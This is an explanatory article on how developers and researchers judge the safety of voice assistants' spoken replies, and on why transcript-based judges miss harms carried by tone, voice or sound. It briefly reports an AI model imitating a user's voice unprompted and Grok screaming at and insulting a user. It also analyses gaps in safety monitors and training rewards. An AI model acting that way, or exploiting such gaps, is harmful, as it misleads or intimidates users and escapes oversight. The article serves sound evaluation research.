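# Judging the safety of spoken replies: transcripts, audio judges and human listeners

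## How are spoken replies checked for safety now?

A voice assistant is a program that answers spoken requests in speech. Before release, and often afterwards, its developer tries to measure how often its answers break a safety policy, for example by giving instructions for a crime or encouraging self-harm. Developers worked out most of the methods for this on chatbots that answer in writing. A voice assistant's answer, here called a spoken reply, is audio that contains words but also a voice, a manner of speaking and sometimes sounds other than speech.

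Systems that speak their replies use one of two designs. The older one chains three programs. A speech recogniser turns the user's speech into text, a language model writes an answer, and a synthesiser reads it aloud, usually in a fixed voice. A safety filter can check the full text of the answer before the user hears any of it, and the synthesiser adds little that could change the verdict.

In the newer design a single model takes in sound and produces sound, so no script written beforehand determines how the reply will sound. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, is the best-known early example. According to its safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), one neural network processes all inputs and outputs, and the model answers after 320 milliseconds on average, about as quickly as people do in conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-realtime and Realtime API updates for production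 voice agents* (2025), which announced a later model for developers, promotes lower delay and the preservation of nuance that a chain loses. A developer can tell gpt-realtime to speak quickly and professionally, or empathetically in a French accent. OpenAI makes a similar case for GPT-Live-1, its 2026 voice model, which handles incoming and outgoing audio together and so avoids the brittle handoffs between the links of a chain.

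A few terms recur from here on. A transcript is the written words of a spoken reply, usually the output of a speech recogniser. Word error rate measures how far a transcript departs from what the speaker actually said:

word error rate = (words substituted + words dropped + words inserted) ÷ words actually spoken

If the recogniser drops one word of a twenty-word reply and gets another wrong, the word error rate is 10%. A text judge is a classifier or language model that decides from the transcript alone whether a reply is safe. An audio judge is a language model that accepts sound as input and rates or compares the recordings. Tone means how someone says the words: pitch, loudness, speed, emphasis and voice quality. Researchers usually call it prosody or paralinguistic cues.

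### Transcribe, then judge

The GPT-4o card describes the standard check, which starts from an existing written test, such as a set of questions that a safe model should refuse to answer. OpenAI used its own synthesiser, Voice Engine, to read each question aloud, and GPT-4o replied to the recording in speech. OpenAI then ran the transcript of the reply through the same rule-based classifier it used for written answers. "We always score only the textual content of the model output," OpenAI wrote, except in cases such as voice cloning, where a separate classifier compares the voice with the approved ones.

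When OpenAI gave the model the tests in writing, 0.95 of the answers counted as "not unsafe", compared with 0.93 when it gave them in speech. The card also reports scores for avoiding needless refusals, which were 0.81 for text and 0.82 for audio. OpenAI concluded that the refusals it had trained into the model's written answers carried over well to its spoken ones.

That conclusion is fair, but it applies only to the words, because both figures come from a classifier that received only text. A refusal in a kind voice and a refusal in a jeering one get the same score, and so does a harmless sentence with a scream behind it. The 0.93 means that GPT-4o seldom spoke sentences that would have been unsafe in print, but it doesn't measure anything else in the recording.

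The two-point gap, from five unsafe replies in a hundred to seven, is hard to interpret even as a measure of the words alone. GPT-4o may have complied a little more readily when asked aloud. But OpenAI warned that an apparent mistake by the model could come from the synthesiser garbling the question. An error in the transcript of the reply could also change the score.

OpenAI acknowledged several limits of the method. Some written tests, such as those with equations or code, do not work when read aloud, so OpenAI skipped or rewrote them. Synthetic requests may also differ from the way people talk to an assistant, with varied intonation, background noise and other people talking over them. Most relevant here, the generated audio may have properties that the text does not capture, such as background noises, sound effects or an unexpected voice. OpenAI suggested running additional classifiers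 on the audio alongside the transcript score.

The safeguards in the released product also relied on transcripts. OpenAI ran its existing moderation model, a classifier for harmful writing, over transcripts of both the user's speech and the assistant's, and blocked the reply if either contained harmful language. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech on the ground that it may be more evocative or more harmful aloud than in writing, yet it enforced this restriction with a text filter on the transcript of the user's request. A developer can reasonably rely on transcripts when the words alone reveal the harm, but this offers no protection when they don't.

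OpenAI's tests did include sound, mostly in the user's speech. To find out whether GPT-4o treated speakers differently, OpenAI varied the user's voice, using three of its own preset voices and 27 English samples from speakers of many countries. It kept the assistant's voice fixed, using the preset "shimmer". OpenAI found no variation in safety behaviour across the users' voices. Because the assistant's voice never changed, the experiment could not have shown whether the same answer becomes more harmful in a different assistant voice.

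People also heard the model. Between March and June 2024, more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them, probed it for failures. In the last phase, they held live conversations with it through the iPhone app. OpenAI also ran an experiment on how much the voice could sway listeners' political opinions. The testers' findings prompted several of the measurements in the card, but the score for disallowed content comes from transcripts.

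Weidinger and colleagues described the general problem a year earlier in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), a review of how researchers test generative models for harm. They say that transcribing audio for use with existing text evaluations is a tractable first step, but that it loses information.

### What developers report in 2025 and 2026

The documents that accompany newer voice models contain less about safety checks on spoken replies than the GPT-4o card did. In August 2025, OpenAI published scores for gpt-realtime on reasoning, following instructions and calling outside tools, but no new safety scores. It referred readers to its October 2024 beta announcement for its safety approach and system card details. It also mentioned classifiers that monitor live sessions and can halt conversations that violate its guidelines on harmful content, but didn't say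 whether they work on transcripts or audio. The gpt-realtime announcement therefore contains no evidence that anyone judged the audio of the replies, although the model's main advance over its predecessor was more expressive speech.

The most recent detailed document is OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026). GPT-Live is the family of models that now powers ChatGPT Voice, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). These models are full-duplex, meaning they can take in and produce speech at the same time. OpenAI built two new sets of safety tests for them, which it calls "voice-native".

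The first set uses recordings of real users who had agreed to share them. The second uses synthetic speech from scripts that OpenAI generated based on its safety policies to cover rare and difficult cases. OpenAI deliberately filled both sets with material that the older voice models handled badly, so the scores do not show how often failures occur in ordinary use. On the real recordings, the score for illicit behaviour rose from 0.74 for the previous model to 0.97 for GPT-Live-1, and the score for self-harm rose from 0.89 to 0.96. The score for emotional reliance, meaning a user's unhealthy dependence on the assistant, fell from 0.88 to 0.82, but OpenAI reports that this drop is not statistically significant. Gains were larger on the synthetic set, for instance from 0.61 to 0.97 on gore and from 0.57 to 0.84 on mental health.

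OpenAI's account leaves open whether the evaluator received the model's replies as sound or as text. For the real recordings, OpenAI describes transcribing the user's audio, generating the model's response and then evaluating "that response for safety". This wording also leaves open whether the model received the recording or only its transcript. The description of the synthetic set settles that point, since OpenAI used those prompts as audio inputs, but not how the evaluator received the replies. "Voice-native" therefore describes where the requests came from, and may or may not describe how anyone judged the replies. The difference is especially important for emotional reliance, where a warm or intimate manner could plausibly matter as much as the wording.

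Other parts of the same card address sound more explicitly. OpenAI's internal and external testers examined child-like voices, impersonation, speaker identification and audio distortions. They found that voice cloning and impersonation complied with policy by default, and OpenAI concentrated its fixes on other areas, including sexual content and self-harm. These findings come from testers who were deliberately looking for problems, and the card gives no rates for them. In the live product, OpenAI checks inputs and generated outputs during the conversation, and the system can steer or interrupt a reply, play a spoken safety message or end the call. Here too, OpenAI does not say whether the check works on words or on sound.

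The best evidence for other companies is a survey in *Safety and Fairness Gaps in Speech Models Across Languages* (Savoldi, Papi and colleagues, 2026). It covers 38 speech models that can follow open-ended instructions, four of them proprietary. Savoldi, Papi and colleagues searched the models' cards, technical reports and papers for terms such as "safety", "toxicity", "jailbreak" and "red teaming", and recorded which languages and which kinds of input and output the evaluations covered. Only 11 of the 38 models had a documented safety evaluation. The documents for three more addressed safety without naming the languages tested.

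Savoldi and colleagues' survey of 38 releases lists 11 documented safety evaluations, ten of which tested only text output. The only exception was the evaluation of Raon Speech, an English and Korean model from the Korean company KRAFTON, which is listed as covering both text and speech. The survey selected models that accept speech, but such models don't necessarily produce it, and checking the text is enough for a model that answers only in writing. The count of ten therefore overstates how many developers overlooked the sound of a reply.

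The four proprietary entries are thinner still:

| Model | What Savoldi and colleagues found documented | Was the reply's audio judged? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 (Google) | Safety training or filtering, and adversarial tests with text and images as input and text as output | No, on this record |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic (Amazon) | Safety training or filtering, and adversarial tests, with no languages or kinds of output given | Not stated |
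| gpt-realtime-2 (OpenAI) | Safety training or filtering, but no adversarial tests | No evaluation recorded |
| Grok Voice Agent (xAI) | Neither | No evaluation recorded |

The entry for gpt-realtime-2 is notable because the product is designed for speech. Microsoft's *gpt-realtime-2* catalogue page, for a version dated 7 May 2026, describes a model that takes live audio, reasons over it and generates audio in response. Companies may do more safety testing than they publish, and a keyword search can miss a test that a developer described in other terms.

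### How research benchmarks score replies

Academic researchers have more freedom to design a safety check around sound, and they have used it mainly in designing the requests. Savoldi and colleagues built the RedVox benchmark because most earlier tests relied on English and on synthetic voices. Fifty-two researchers from seven European institutions recorded themselves reading harmful or stereotyped sentences in English, French, Italian, Spanish and German. A participant might say "I want to buy an unregistered firearm" aloud and add the actual request in writing. In a second version, the entire harmful request was in text, and the audio contained only silence or noise.

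GPT-5.5 served as a text judge for eight models, including gpt-realtime-2. It read each request and response, rated the response safe, controversial or unsafe, and separately decided whether it related to the request at all. The relevance check identifies replies that were "safe by accident", where the model misunderstood the request and said something harmless. On safety ratings alone, gpt-realtime-2 was the safest of the eight, but 9.9% of its answers were safe only by accident, so part of its good score reflects poor comprehension. Across all models, clearly unsafe answers were about twice as common in the other four languages (10.0%) as in English (5.1%), and spoken requests drew more controversial or unsafe answers than written ones.

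All of this depends on the wording of the answers. Savoldi and colleagues used a speech recogniser, OpenAI's Whisper, only to transcribe the spoken requests, so that GPT-5.5 would know what the user had asked. They say they chose this approach because of the "currently suboptimal performance of audio-based judges".

A second benchmark, *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), is more relevant but still doesn't judge how the reply sounds. It has 22 tasks in English and Chinese on safety, fairness and privacy. In about half of them the harmful content is in the words, while in the rest the words are harmless and only the sound of the request gives reason for caution. For example, a child asks how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech asks for directions to drive home. Wang and colleagues kept the transcript fixed and changed only the audio, so a model that ignored the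 sound would have no reason to change its answer.

Models mostly ignored the cue that the speaker was a child. GPT-4o-Audio answered the child directly every time. Qwen3-Omni, an open model from Alibaba, could tell a child's voice from an adult's in 90.0% of cases when asked outright, but it took the child into account in only 0.5% of its answers. The right answer was usually clear from text, since the safest of three strong text models answered appropriately 92.5% of the time when Wang and colleagues wrote the cue into the transcript ("The speaker is a child").

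VoxSafeBench tests whether models act on the sound they receive, but it scored their answers as text. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only language model, labelled the open-ended answers, and OpenAI's moderation service rated their toxicity. For the tasks that depend on sound, an answer earned credit only if it named the cue in words, for example by mentioning that the user seemed to be a child. In one task, an angry user asks how to handle a freshly sharpened knife, and the expected answer acknowledges the anger and calms things down. A person might do much of the calming by voice, but an assistant that slowed down and softened its tone without mentioning the user's anger would earn no credit.

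Wang and colleagues also used word error rate to filter the test clips. They transcribed every synthetic clip with Whisper and discarded any with an error rate above 5%. The filter removed 9.2% of the clips in African-accented English and 6.8% of those in Indian English, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% across the Chinese varieties. These clips were requests, but a recogniser that is less accurate with some accents would also be less accurate on replies if an assistant spoke in those accents.

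### Why developers keep transcribing

The most explicit reason for checking transcripts is that developers can reuse their text tests. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that converting these tests to speech let it keep its existing datasets and safety measurement tools, which greatly expanded the evaluations it could use. Reusing policies matters as much as reusing tools. A safety policy for written answers already defines what counts as instructions for a crime or encouragement of self-harm, and a text judge can apply it to a transcript unchanged. There are no equally settled rules for when a tone of voice becomes a violation.

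Scoring transcripts with a text classifier also lets a company that offers the same assistant in writing and in speech check whether the spoken version is less safe. The 0.95 and 0.93 in the GPT-4o card can be compared because the same classifier produced both. An audio judge would have its own error rate and quirks, so a gap between its score and a text judge's could come from the judges rather than the replies. In 2026 OpenAI still described GPT-Live's system-level safeguards as designed to be on par with those for its text models, with some additions for voice.

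Cost and speed are probably important reasons too, though the argument for this is mostly arithmetic. The RedVox evaluation covered more than 62,000 answers. If each were a ten-second recording, one person would need over 170 hours to hear them all. Savoldi and colleagues had people annotate 250 answers and used GPT-5.5 for the rest. In a live product, a filter has to act before the user hears the harmful part, and a text classifier that already runs in the company's chat product is the obvious choice.

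There is also some evidence that text judges can reliably assess the wording of an answer. On those 250 answers, GPT-5.5 reached a macro F1 score (an average over the categories, with 1 as perfect) of 0.89 when it only had to separate safe answers from the rest, and 0.79 when it also had to tell controversial answers from unsafe ones. Human annotators found the finer distinction harder too. Wang and colleagues had three people and two further language models label 480 answers from the tasks that called for the most judgment, and found substantial agreement, with a kappa of 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. These checks support using a text judge to assess an answer's words. They cannot reveal errors caused by ignoring the sound, because both studies label answers by their content and have no category for a reply with acceptable words and a menacing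 delivery.

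## Which harms can a spoken reply carry that its words do not show?

A judge can find a harm only if the evidence for it is in the material the judge receives. In a spoken reply, that evidence may be in the words, the tone, the voice used, a sound that isn't speech, or the combination of a particular voice with particular words. Harms under the same heading of a safety policy can differ in where the evidence is. Harassment, for example, can lie in an insult or in the way an assistant says something polite.

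### Where the evidence lies

The simplest case is a reply that explains how to forge a prescription. The transcript contains all the evidence needed to judge it, since the instructions work equally well in any voice.

Tone can turn harmless words into a threat. Suppose a user mentions being home alone and the assistant answers, "I'll be right here all night." The sentence is companionable in a warm voice but frightening in a slow, cold one. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Probing Speech-Specific Risks in Large Multimodal Models*, proposed eight categories of risk in which delivery can alter the meaning of an utterance. Two of them, malicious sarcasm and threats, are forms of hostility. The other six are malicious imitation and stereotypical bias, each divided into age, gender and ethnicity. The study examined whether models could detect these risks in speech generally, but a synthetic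 voice could carry any of them.

The voice itself can also do harm. Weidinger and colleagues (2023) point out that synthetic audio in a particular person's voice may appropriate their identity or defame them, and that a transcript would not reveal this. While testing GPT-4o, OpenAI observed rare instances in which the model unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice, which a transcript would not show either.

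*Not My Voice!* (2024), a taxonomy of harms from speech generators, draws on reported incidents, including fake recordings of politicians, bogus threats phoned to the police and companies that sold synthetic copies of voice actors' voices. In most of these cases someone deliberately used a speech generator, so they are weak evidence about what assistants do when they answer users. The voice actors' cases are still relevant, because whether the use of a voice is legitimate depends partly on consent, which no judge can determine from the recording alone. Some of the actors had signed contracts years before current generative AI existed, and said they had not realised what they were agreeing to.

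Non-speech sounds are rarer in replies, but they do occur. xAI's Grok 3 has a voice setting called "Unhinged". When the AI researcher Riley Goodside repeatedly interrupted it, the assistant screamed for 30 seconds, insulted him and ended the conversation, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI screams louder than the competition*. A transcript containing only words would include the insults but not the scream. Music raises copyright concerns, and a hummed melody has no words to transcribe. OpenAI built filters to block music in GPT-4o's output and, in the first limited release of its voice mode, told the model not to sing.

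In a voice-content combination, the harm arises only when a particular voice says particular words. An assistant can safely read the line "I am withdrawing from the election" from a novel in its usual voice. It might also imitate a well-known candidate in an obvious parody about breakfast. But a convincing copy of the candidate's voice saying that line could mislead voters. A check on the words and a separate check on the voice might each pass the recording, so the harm could be missed unless someone combines their results.

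### Harms that are visible in the transcript but worse when heard

Some harmful replies are recognisable from their words, but the sound makes them worse. OpenAI restricted erotic and violent speech in GPT-4o for this reason. OpenAI's outside testers, who got the model to repeat false claims and produce conspiracy theories, also feared that these would be more persuasive aloud, especially if the user told the model to speak emotively or emphatically.

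OpenAI's persuasion experiment provides only indirect evidence on whether sound adds persuasive force, because it compared a synthetic voice with a human one rather than spoken claims with the same claims in writing. In a survey of more than 3,800 people in the United States, audio clips voiced by GPT-4o shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips made by humans. Conversations with the model had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person.

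If every spoken version of a violent passage is somewhat worse than the written one, a developer can compensate by setting a stricter threshold for transcripts of speech than for written chat. The stricter threshold doesn't help when the harm depends on the performance, because a text judge would give a flat reading of the passage the same score as one full of sobbing.

### The AudioSafetyBench taxonomy

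Kang and colleagues (2026), in *AudioGuard*, offer a more detailed classification as part of AudioSafetyBench, a set of recordings for testing safety filters. They collected the public safety policies of more than 20 audio platforms, including Spotify for podcasts, Zoom for meetings, WhatsApp and Discord for messages and voice chat, and Twitch for live streams. With the help of a language model, they extracted the enforceable rules and merged them into one hierarchy. The labels fit the five locations of evidence as follows:

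| Where the evidence lies | Labels used by Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Words | Hate, sexual, self-harm, violence, weapons, privacy, criminal, harassment, drugs, illegal, unauthorised advice, misinformation, fraud, terrorism, other risks |
| Tone | None |
| Voice used | More than 6,000 named celebrities and public figures; child |
| Non-speech sound | Gunfire or explosions, distress, sexual sounds, breaking or forced entry, violence or struggle, crashes |
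| Voice-content combination | No label of its own; a rule pairs a voice label with a content label, such as a child's voice with sexual content |

The taxonomy covers much that a transcript omits, and it treats combinations as a distinct risk. It is based on platform policies, which mostly govern what people upload or say to one another, and this may be why its labels include gunfire but no sneering or menace. "I'll be right here all night", said in a threatening tone by an unfamiliar adult voice, would count as safe content from an unknown speaker, with no harmful sound event.

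The voice labels also have a gap, because they cover children and a long list of public figures but not private individuals. If a reply imitated the user's voice, as GPT-4o's replies occasionally did, it would get the label "unknown speaker" unless the user was a child or one of those public figures. A developer using the taxonomy would need to add a check that the assistant had kept its assigned voice.

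### The same-words test

A harm depends on how a reply sounds if two recordings with identical words deserve different verdicts. The user, request, earlier conversation and product must also be the same for both recordings, so that only the sound can account for the difference. Wang and colleagues applied the same idea to users' requests in VoxSafeBench.

The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, includes an example in which the same words can either follow the rules or break them (OpenAI, 2025). A user asks about Mount Everest, and the assistant describes the mountain in one sentence. The answer complies if the assistant keeps the same voice, but is a violation if it switches unprompted to a Nepalese accent. The rule is about respectful style and the harm is mild, but no transcript could show which of the two answers the user heard.

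The word "deserve" makes the test depend on a policy, and some cases are hard because policies are vague or differ. For example, an assistant might tell a user who is nervous about a job interview, "I'm sure you'll do brilliantly." A policy against demeaning users allows a sincere delivery but not a sneering one, so the harm is in the sound. If the user had asked for a sarcastic coach, both deliveries might be acceptable.

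A crisis-line referral in a bored voice is harder to judge. The user has mentioned suicide, and the assistant gives the correct number and urges them to call. OpenAI's Model Spec asks that the voice signal an appropriate level of engagement, so the bored reply falls short on style. Whether it is also unsafe depends on what the safety policy is for. A policy that requires only the referral would pass it, while one meant to get the user to call might fail it. The second policy seems closer to the purpose of a referral, but it relies on the assumption that a bored voice makes users less likely to call, which would need evidence.

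If the assistant reads a news story about a fire with a siren in the background, removing the siren doesn't change the verdict, since both versions are harmless. Kang and colleagues included benign recordings, such as sirens in films, to catch filters that block too much. The same siren could be dangerous if a navigation assistant played it to a driver for no reason, so the type of sound alone doesn't determine whether a reply is safe. A cough in the middle of a recipe may be a flaw in the synthesis, but it gives no reason to call the reply unsafe. An audio judge that did so would be flagging an oddity in the recording rather than a harm.

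### Why a better text judge cannot pass the test

The limitation follows from what a text judge receives. Write T(a) and T(b) for the transcripts of recordings a and b, and J for the judge's verdict on a transcript. Then:

if T(a) = T(b), then J(T(a)) = J(T(b))

If two recordings have the same transcript but only one is safe, a judge that reads only the transcript must be wrong about one of them. This is true however capable the judge is, and even if the speech recogniser makes no mistakes.

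Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 spoken replies that all consist of the sentence "I'll be right here all night." It says 950 of them pleasantly and 50 menacingly. A text judge that passes the sentence misses all 50 menacing replies, while one that flags it catches those 50 but also wrongly flags the 950 pleasant ones.

Flagging some of the replies at random makes the judge less accurate. If it flags a share p of them, it will on average miss 50 × (1 − p) menacing replies and wrongly flag 950 × p pleasant ones. That is 50 + 900p errors in total, which is lowest when p is zero. The most accurate text judge therefore passes every reply, scoring 95% while catching no menacing ones. A developer might still prefer to flag the sentence every time, but only if missing a menacing reply were more than 19 times as bad as wrongly flagging a pleasant one.

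If the transcript includes the user's request for a villain's voice, a text judge can guess that a menacing delivery is more likely. It still can't distinguish two replies to that request that differ only in delivery. The judge could also use a note added to the transcript, such as "[menacingly]". But a person or an audio model would first have to listen to the reply and decide that it was menacing, so the quality of the verdict would depend on that earlier judgement.

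More generally, if a share q of the replies with a given text are unsafe because of how they sound, a text judge will be wrong about at least q or 1 − q of them, whichever is smaller. Averaging this minimum over all the texts an assistant produces gives the lowest error rate any text judge could reach.

### What a transcript score teaches a model

The same limitation applies when a developer uses the judge's score for training. One common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model produce several answers to the same prompt, scores them, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. If a text judge supplies the only score, a warm and a menacing rendering of the same sentence get equal rewards, so training may make the sentence more or less common, but the reward doesn't favour the warm rendering.

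An experiment on speech synthesis suggests that the result can be worse than indifference. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025) trained a Korean synthesiser with GRPO. The reward combined a low character error rate (the letter-by-letter counterpart of word error rate) with a likelihood score, which roughly reflects how predictable the speech was to a model. Then 27 listeners compared pairs of recordings from nine systems and chose the one with the more natural pitch and flow. From their 596 votes, the researchers calculated Elo ratings, the kind used to rank chess players.

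Training cut the character error rate from 2.90% to 2.20%, the lowest of any system tested. It also reduced the variation in pitch, and the synthesiser's rating fell from 1150 to 754, the lowest of the nine. When Shin and colleagues added a reward for similarity to the target speaker, the error rate rose to 42.63% and the synthesiser often failed to stop talking. Training on human preferences, with 200 new pairs of recordings in each round, worked better. After two rounds the rating was 1190 and the error rate 3.60%, but after a third the rating dropped to 1064. With so few votes, the difference between 1150 and 1190 may mean little, but the fall to 754 is hard to dismiss.

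Shin and colleagues rewarded clear speech and measured naturalness, but they did not measure safety. Their result still matters here because it shows that a quality missing from the reward can deteriorate during training. Flat speech is probably easier to transcribe, which would explain why naturalness fell. An assistant trained with a similar reward might lose its warmth along with any menace, and deliver a crisis-line referral in a bored voice. The remedy is to make part of the reward depend on how the speech sounds. Human preferences are one option, and *EmphTTS* (2026) describes another, a separate automatic reward for emphasis.

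### How much of the harm is in the words?

A defender of transcripts can accept all of this but reply that the cases are marginal. The harms that developers worry about most in assistants, such as instructions for making weapons or committing fraud, are in the words, as are all 15 content categories in AudioSafetyBench. OpenAI found that GPT-4o's refusals carried over well from writing to speech, and an assistant that can use only a few preset voices has little opportunity to impersonate anyone. On this view, a text judge catches most of what matters, and a developer can handle the rest with a voice check and a few sound filters.

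This is a good objection, and the logical argument is not enough to answer it. That argument shows that a text judge must make errors whenever the same words have both safe and unsafe renderings, but not how often this happens. If an assistant almost never says acceptable words in an unacceptable way, the text judge's lowest possible error rate is close to zero.

That argument relies on a list of known harms, though, and developers compiled much of that list with tests that scored only text. Counting the categories of harm also doesn't show how many replies are harmful in ways their transcripts miss. AudioSafetyBench can't be used to estimate that number, because Kang and colleagues kept only unsafe recordings that ordinary transcript filters had failed to flag. OpenAI described GPT-4o's imitations of users' voices as rare but gave no rate. To measure how often transcripts miss a harm, a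 developer would have to have people listen to a representative sample of replies whose transcripts had passed the text judge, then count how many verdicts changed. This count would probably be most useful for expressive assistants, which can say the same sentence in more ways.

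## What do transcription errors do to a safety check?

Even a perfect transcript leaves out how a reply sounds. Real transcripts also contain wrong words, which can change the verdict on replies that a text judge should be able to handle. An error can make a safe reply look unsafe (a false alarm) or an unsafe reply look safe (a missed harm).

### Which way each error pushes the verdict

The same kind of error can push either way, depending on the reply. These examples are invented:

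| Error | What the recording contains | What the transcript shows | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped "not" | "Do not mix these cleaners" | "Do mix these cleaners" | False alarm |
| Dropped "not" | "You do not need an ambulance", to a user with chest pain | "You do need an ambulance" | Missed harm |
| Wrong dose | "Take fifty milligrams", when the safe dose is fifteen | "Take fifteen milligrams" | Missed harm |
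| Masked swear word | An obscene insult | A row of asterisks | Missed harm, if the judge can't tell how strong the word was |
| Invented text | A few seconds of silence | A violent sentence | False alarm |
| Invented text | A scream | "Thank you for watching" | Missed harm |
| Deleted laughter | "I'm sorry for your loss", then a laugh | "I'm sorry for your loss" | Missed harm |
| Merged speakers | The user reads out a threat and the assistant objects | Both as the assistant's words | False alarm |

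Errors similar to several of these also occur in transcripts of recordings of people. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, added background noise to 272 simulated medical consultations and transcribed them with large-v3, a widely used version of Whisper. One patient said they didn't see a circular rash, but the transcript omitted the word "don't". In other transcripts, "flights of stairs" became "steps", and two hours of pain became two days. A complaint about an aching ankle ran on into a question about blood in the stool and a statement that the patient took metformin, a diabetes drug.

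Transcription errors in doses and drug names are especially hard for a text judge to notice because the sentence still reads well. Hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, and hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, could each appear in a sensible sentence about tablets. A recogniser chooses words partly by how likely they are in context, so it could even replace an assistant's dangerous figure with the usual one, making the transcript safer than the reply.

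Leaving hesitations out of a transcript rarely affects a check on wording, although a long pause before "yes, that's safe" can convey doubt that the transcript doesn't show. A transcript can also merge the two speakers. Developers can mostly avoid this by recording the assistant's output separately from the user's microphone, but it remains a problem when they have only a mixed recording of both sides talking at once.

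### One wrong word in twenty

Suppose an assistant says, "Do not take more than four of these tablets in a single day, even if the pain keeps you awake." The sentence has 20 words. If the recogniser drops "not" and gets everything else right, then:

word error rate = (0 substituted + 1 dropped + 0 inserted) ÷ 20 = 5%

The transcript now reads as advice to exceed the limit. Suppose another recogniser produces "Do not take more than four of those tablets in one day, even if pain keeps you awake." It has replaced "these" and "a", and dropped "single" and "the":

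word error rate = (2 substituted + 2 dropped + 0 inserted) ÷ 20 = 20%

The second rate is four times as high, but the advice is intact. In a 100-word reply, the dropped "not" would raise the word error rate by only one percentage point. A developer therefore can't work out from a low average rate how many safety verdicts are wrong.

Researchers have proposed measures that give more weight to meaning. *SMART* (2026) counts only the recognition errors that affect meaning. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses the share of utterances whose transcripts lose the intended meaning. A more direct option for a safety check is to run the text judge on both the correct text and the recogniser's version, and count how often its verdict changes.

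Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows that word error rate can understate the consequences of transcription errors. They passed each transcript to a language model that wrote a clinical note, and GPT-5.2 scored the note against facts that physicians had checked. Steady background noise raised Whisper's word error rate by only 0.71 percentage points but nearly doubled the share of unsafe notes, which was 13.6% without added noise. The share reached 66.9% when they mixed in other people's speech at the lowest of three levels.

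"Unsafe" in this experiment means that a note contained a high-risk medical error, not that an assistant broke a content policy. The consultations averaged more than 11 minutes, which gave many opportunities for a serious mistake, so the percentages are a poor guide to short spoken replies. The mechanism still applies to those replies, because a text judge that receives "I see that rash" has no access to the missing "don't", just as the note-writing model had none.

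### Text that nobody spoke

Recognisers sometimes write fluent sentences that match nothing in the recording, an error called hallucination. Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known in *Careless Whisper*. They ran 13,140 short recordings through Whisper twice in the spring of 2023. The speakers were 437 people, some with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers looked for passages that changed between the two runs and were longer than what the person had said, then checked them by hand.

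Whisper added invented text to 312 transcriptions of 187 recordings, or 1.4% of all the recordings. Of those transcriptions, 38% contained something harmful, such as violence, a made-up health condition or a link to a website. One speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a passage about a "terror knife" and the killing of several people. A text judge could easily have flagged that speaker for violence.

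Violent, sexual or stereotyping inventions made up 19% of the 312, or about one in 440 of all the transcriptions. Serious violations may be even rarer in a well-trained assistant. If one reply in 1,000 broke the policy and the judge flagged every such invention, invented text would cause more than twice as many false alarms as there were real violations.

The 2023 rates are out of date. When Koenecke and colleagues retested the 187 recordings that December, only 12 still produced invented text. They ran the same recordings through speech recognisers from five other companies, found no comparable inventions, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison favoured the other companies' recognisers.

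Later work shows that other recognisers invent text too. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people check the output of seven recognisers, three of them from Nvidia, on 3,611 clips from company earnings calls. The recognisers invented text in 21.4% to 43.8% of clips, and Nvidia's three did so in 30.4% to 33.7%. The researchers picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these rates don't represent everyday use. Invented text also appeared in transcripts with word error rates as low as 6.25%, so discarding only the worst transcripts would not remove it. Many inventions were fillers such as "okay", but even for the recognisers that produced mostly minor ones, GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter as severely distorting the meaning.

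Word error rate doesn't apply to audio without speech, because there are no spoken words to divide by. Researchers instead measure how often the recogniser outputs any text. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a rate of 40.3% for Whisper large-v3 from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.9% for the same model on a different test set in *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*.

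The counting rule explains some of the spread. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) tested large-v3 on 42 clips of quiet room noise. The model produced words for 61.9% of the clips and some output, if only a full stop, for all 42. The type of sound also matters. The same model produced words for 97.0% of 600 music clips and 89.9% of 1,168 clips of other non-speech sounds.

Newer speech recognisers seem to invent text less often, though they were measured on different tests. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2% of files containing only noise, and FunASR did so for 29.3%. OpenAI reports that its December 2025 transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 in an internal test with background noise and silence. It doesn't give the underlying rates, so people outside the company can't tell how many hallucinations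 remain.

An ordinary spoken reply is clean speech with few long gaps, so it should rarely cause the transcriber to invent text. Zolkepli ran large-v3 over several collections and looked for two clear signs of failure: words where a separate detector found no speech, and a word fragment repeated six or more times. He found them in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, but in only 0.01% of clips of carefully recorded reading. Invented text is therefore most likely in replies that contain music, a scream or a long silence, and the transcripts of those replies already omit the most.

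Most of the text Whisper hallucinates is also bland. On recordings with no detectable voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in a list of common hallucinations such as "thank you for watching". A developer who saw a blank transcript for a ten-second recording might listen to it, but a polite sentence gives them no reason to check, and the text judge will pass it.

Reducing the number of words a recogniser invents can make it miss real speech. Zolkepli tested a version of Whisper that other developers had adapted for Malay, partly by training it to write nothing for non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of non-speech sounds, but it recovered only 41.1% of short phrases spoken by a synthetic voice, compared with 69.8% for large-v3. It also left the transcript empty for 58.0% of clips that contained repeated speech. A safety team that chose this model to reduce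 false alarms would risk missing harmful speech because it never appeared in the transcript.

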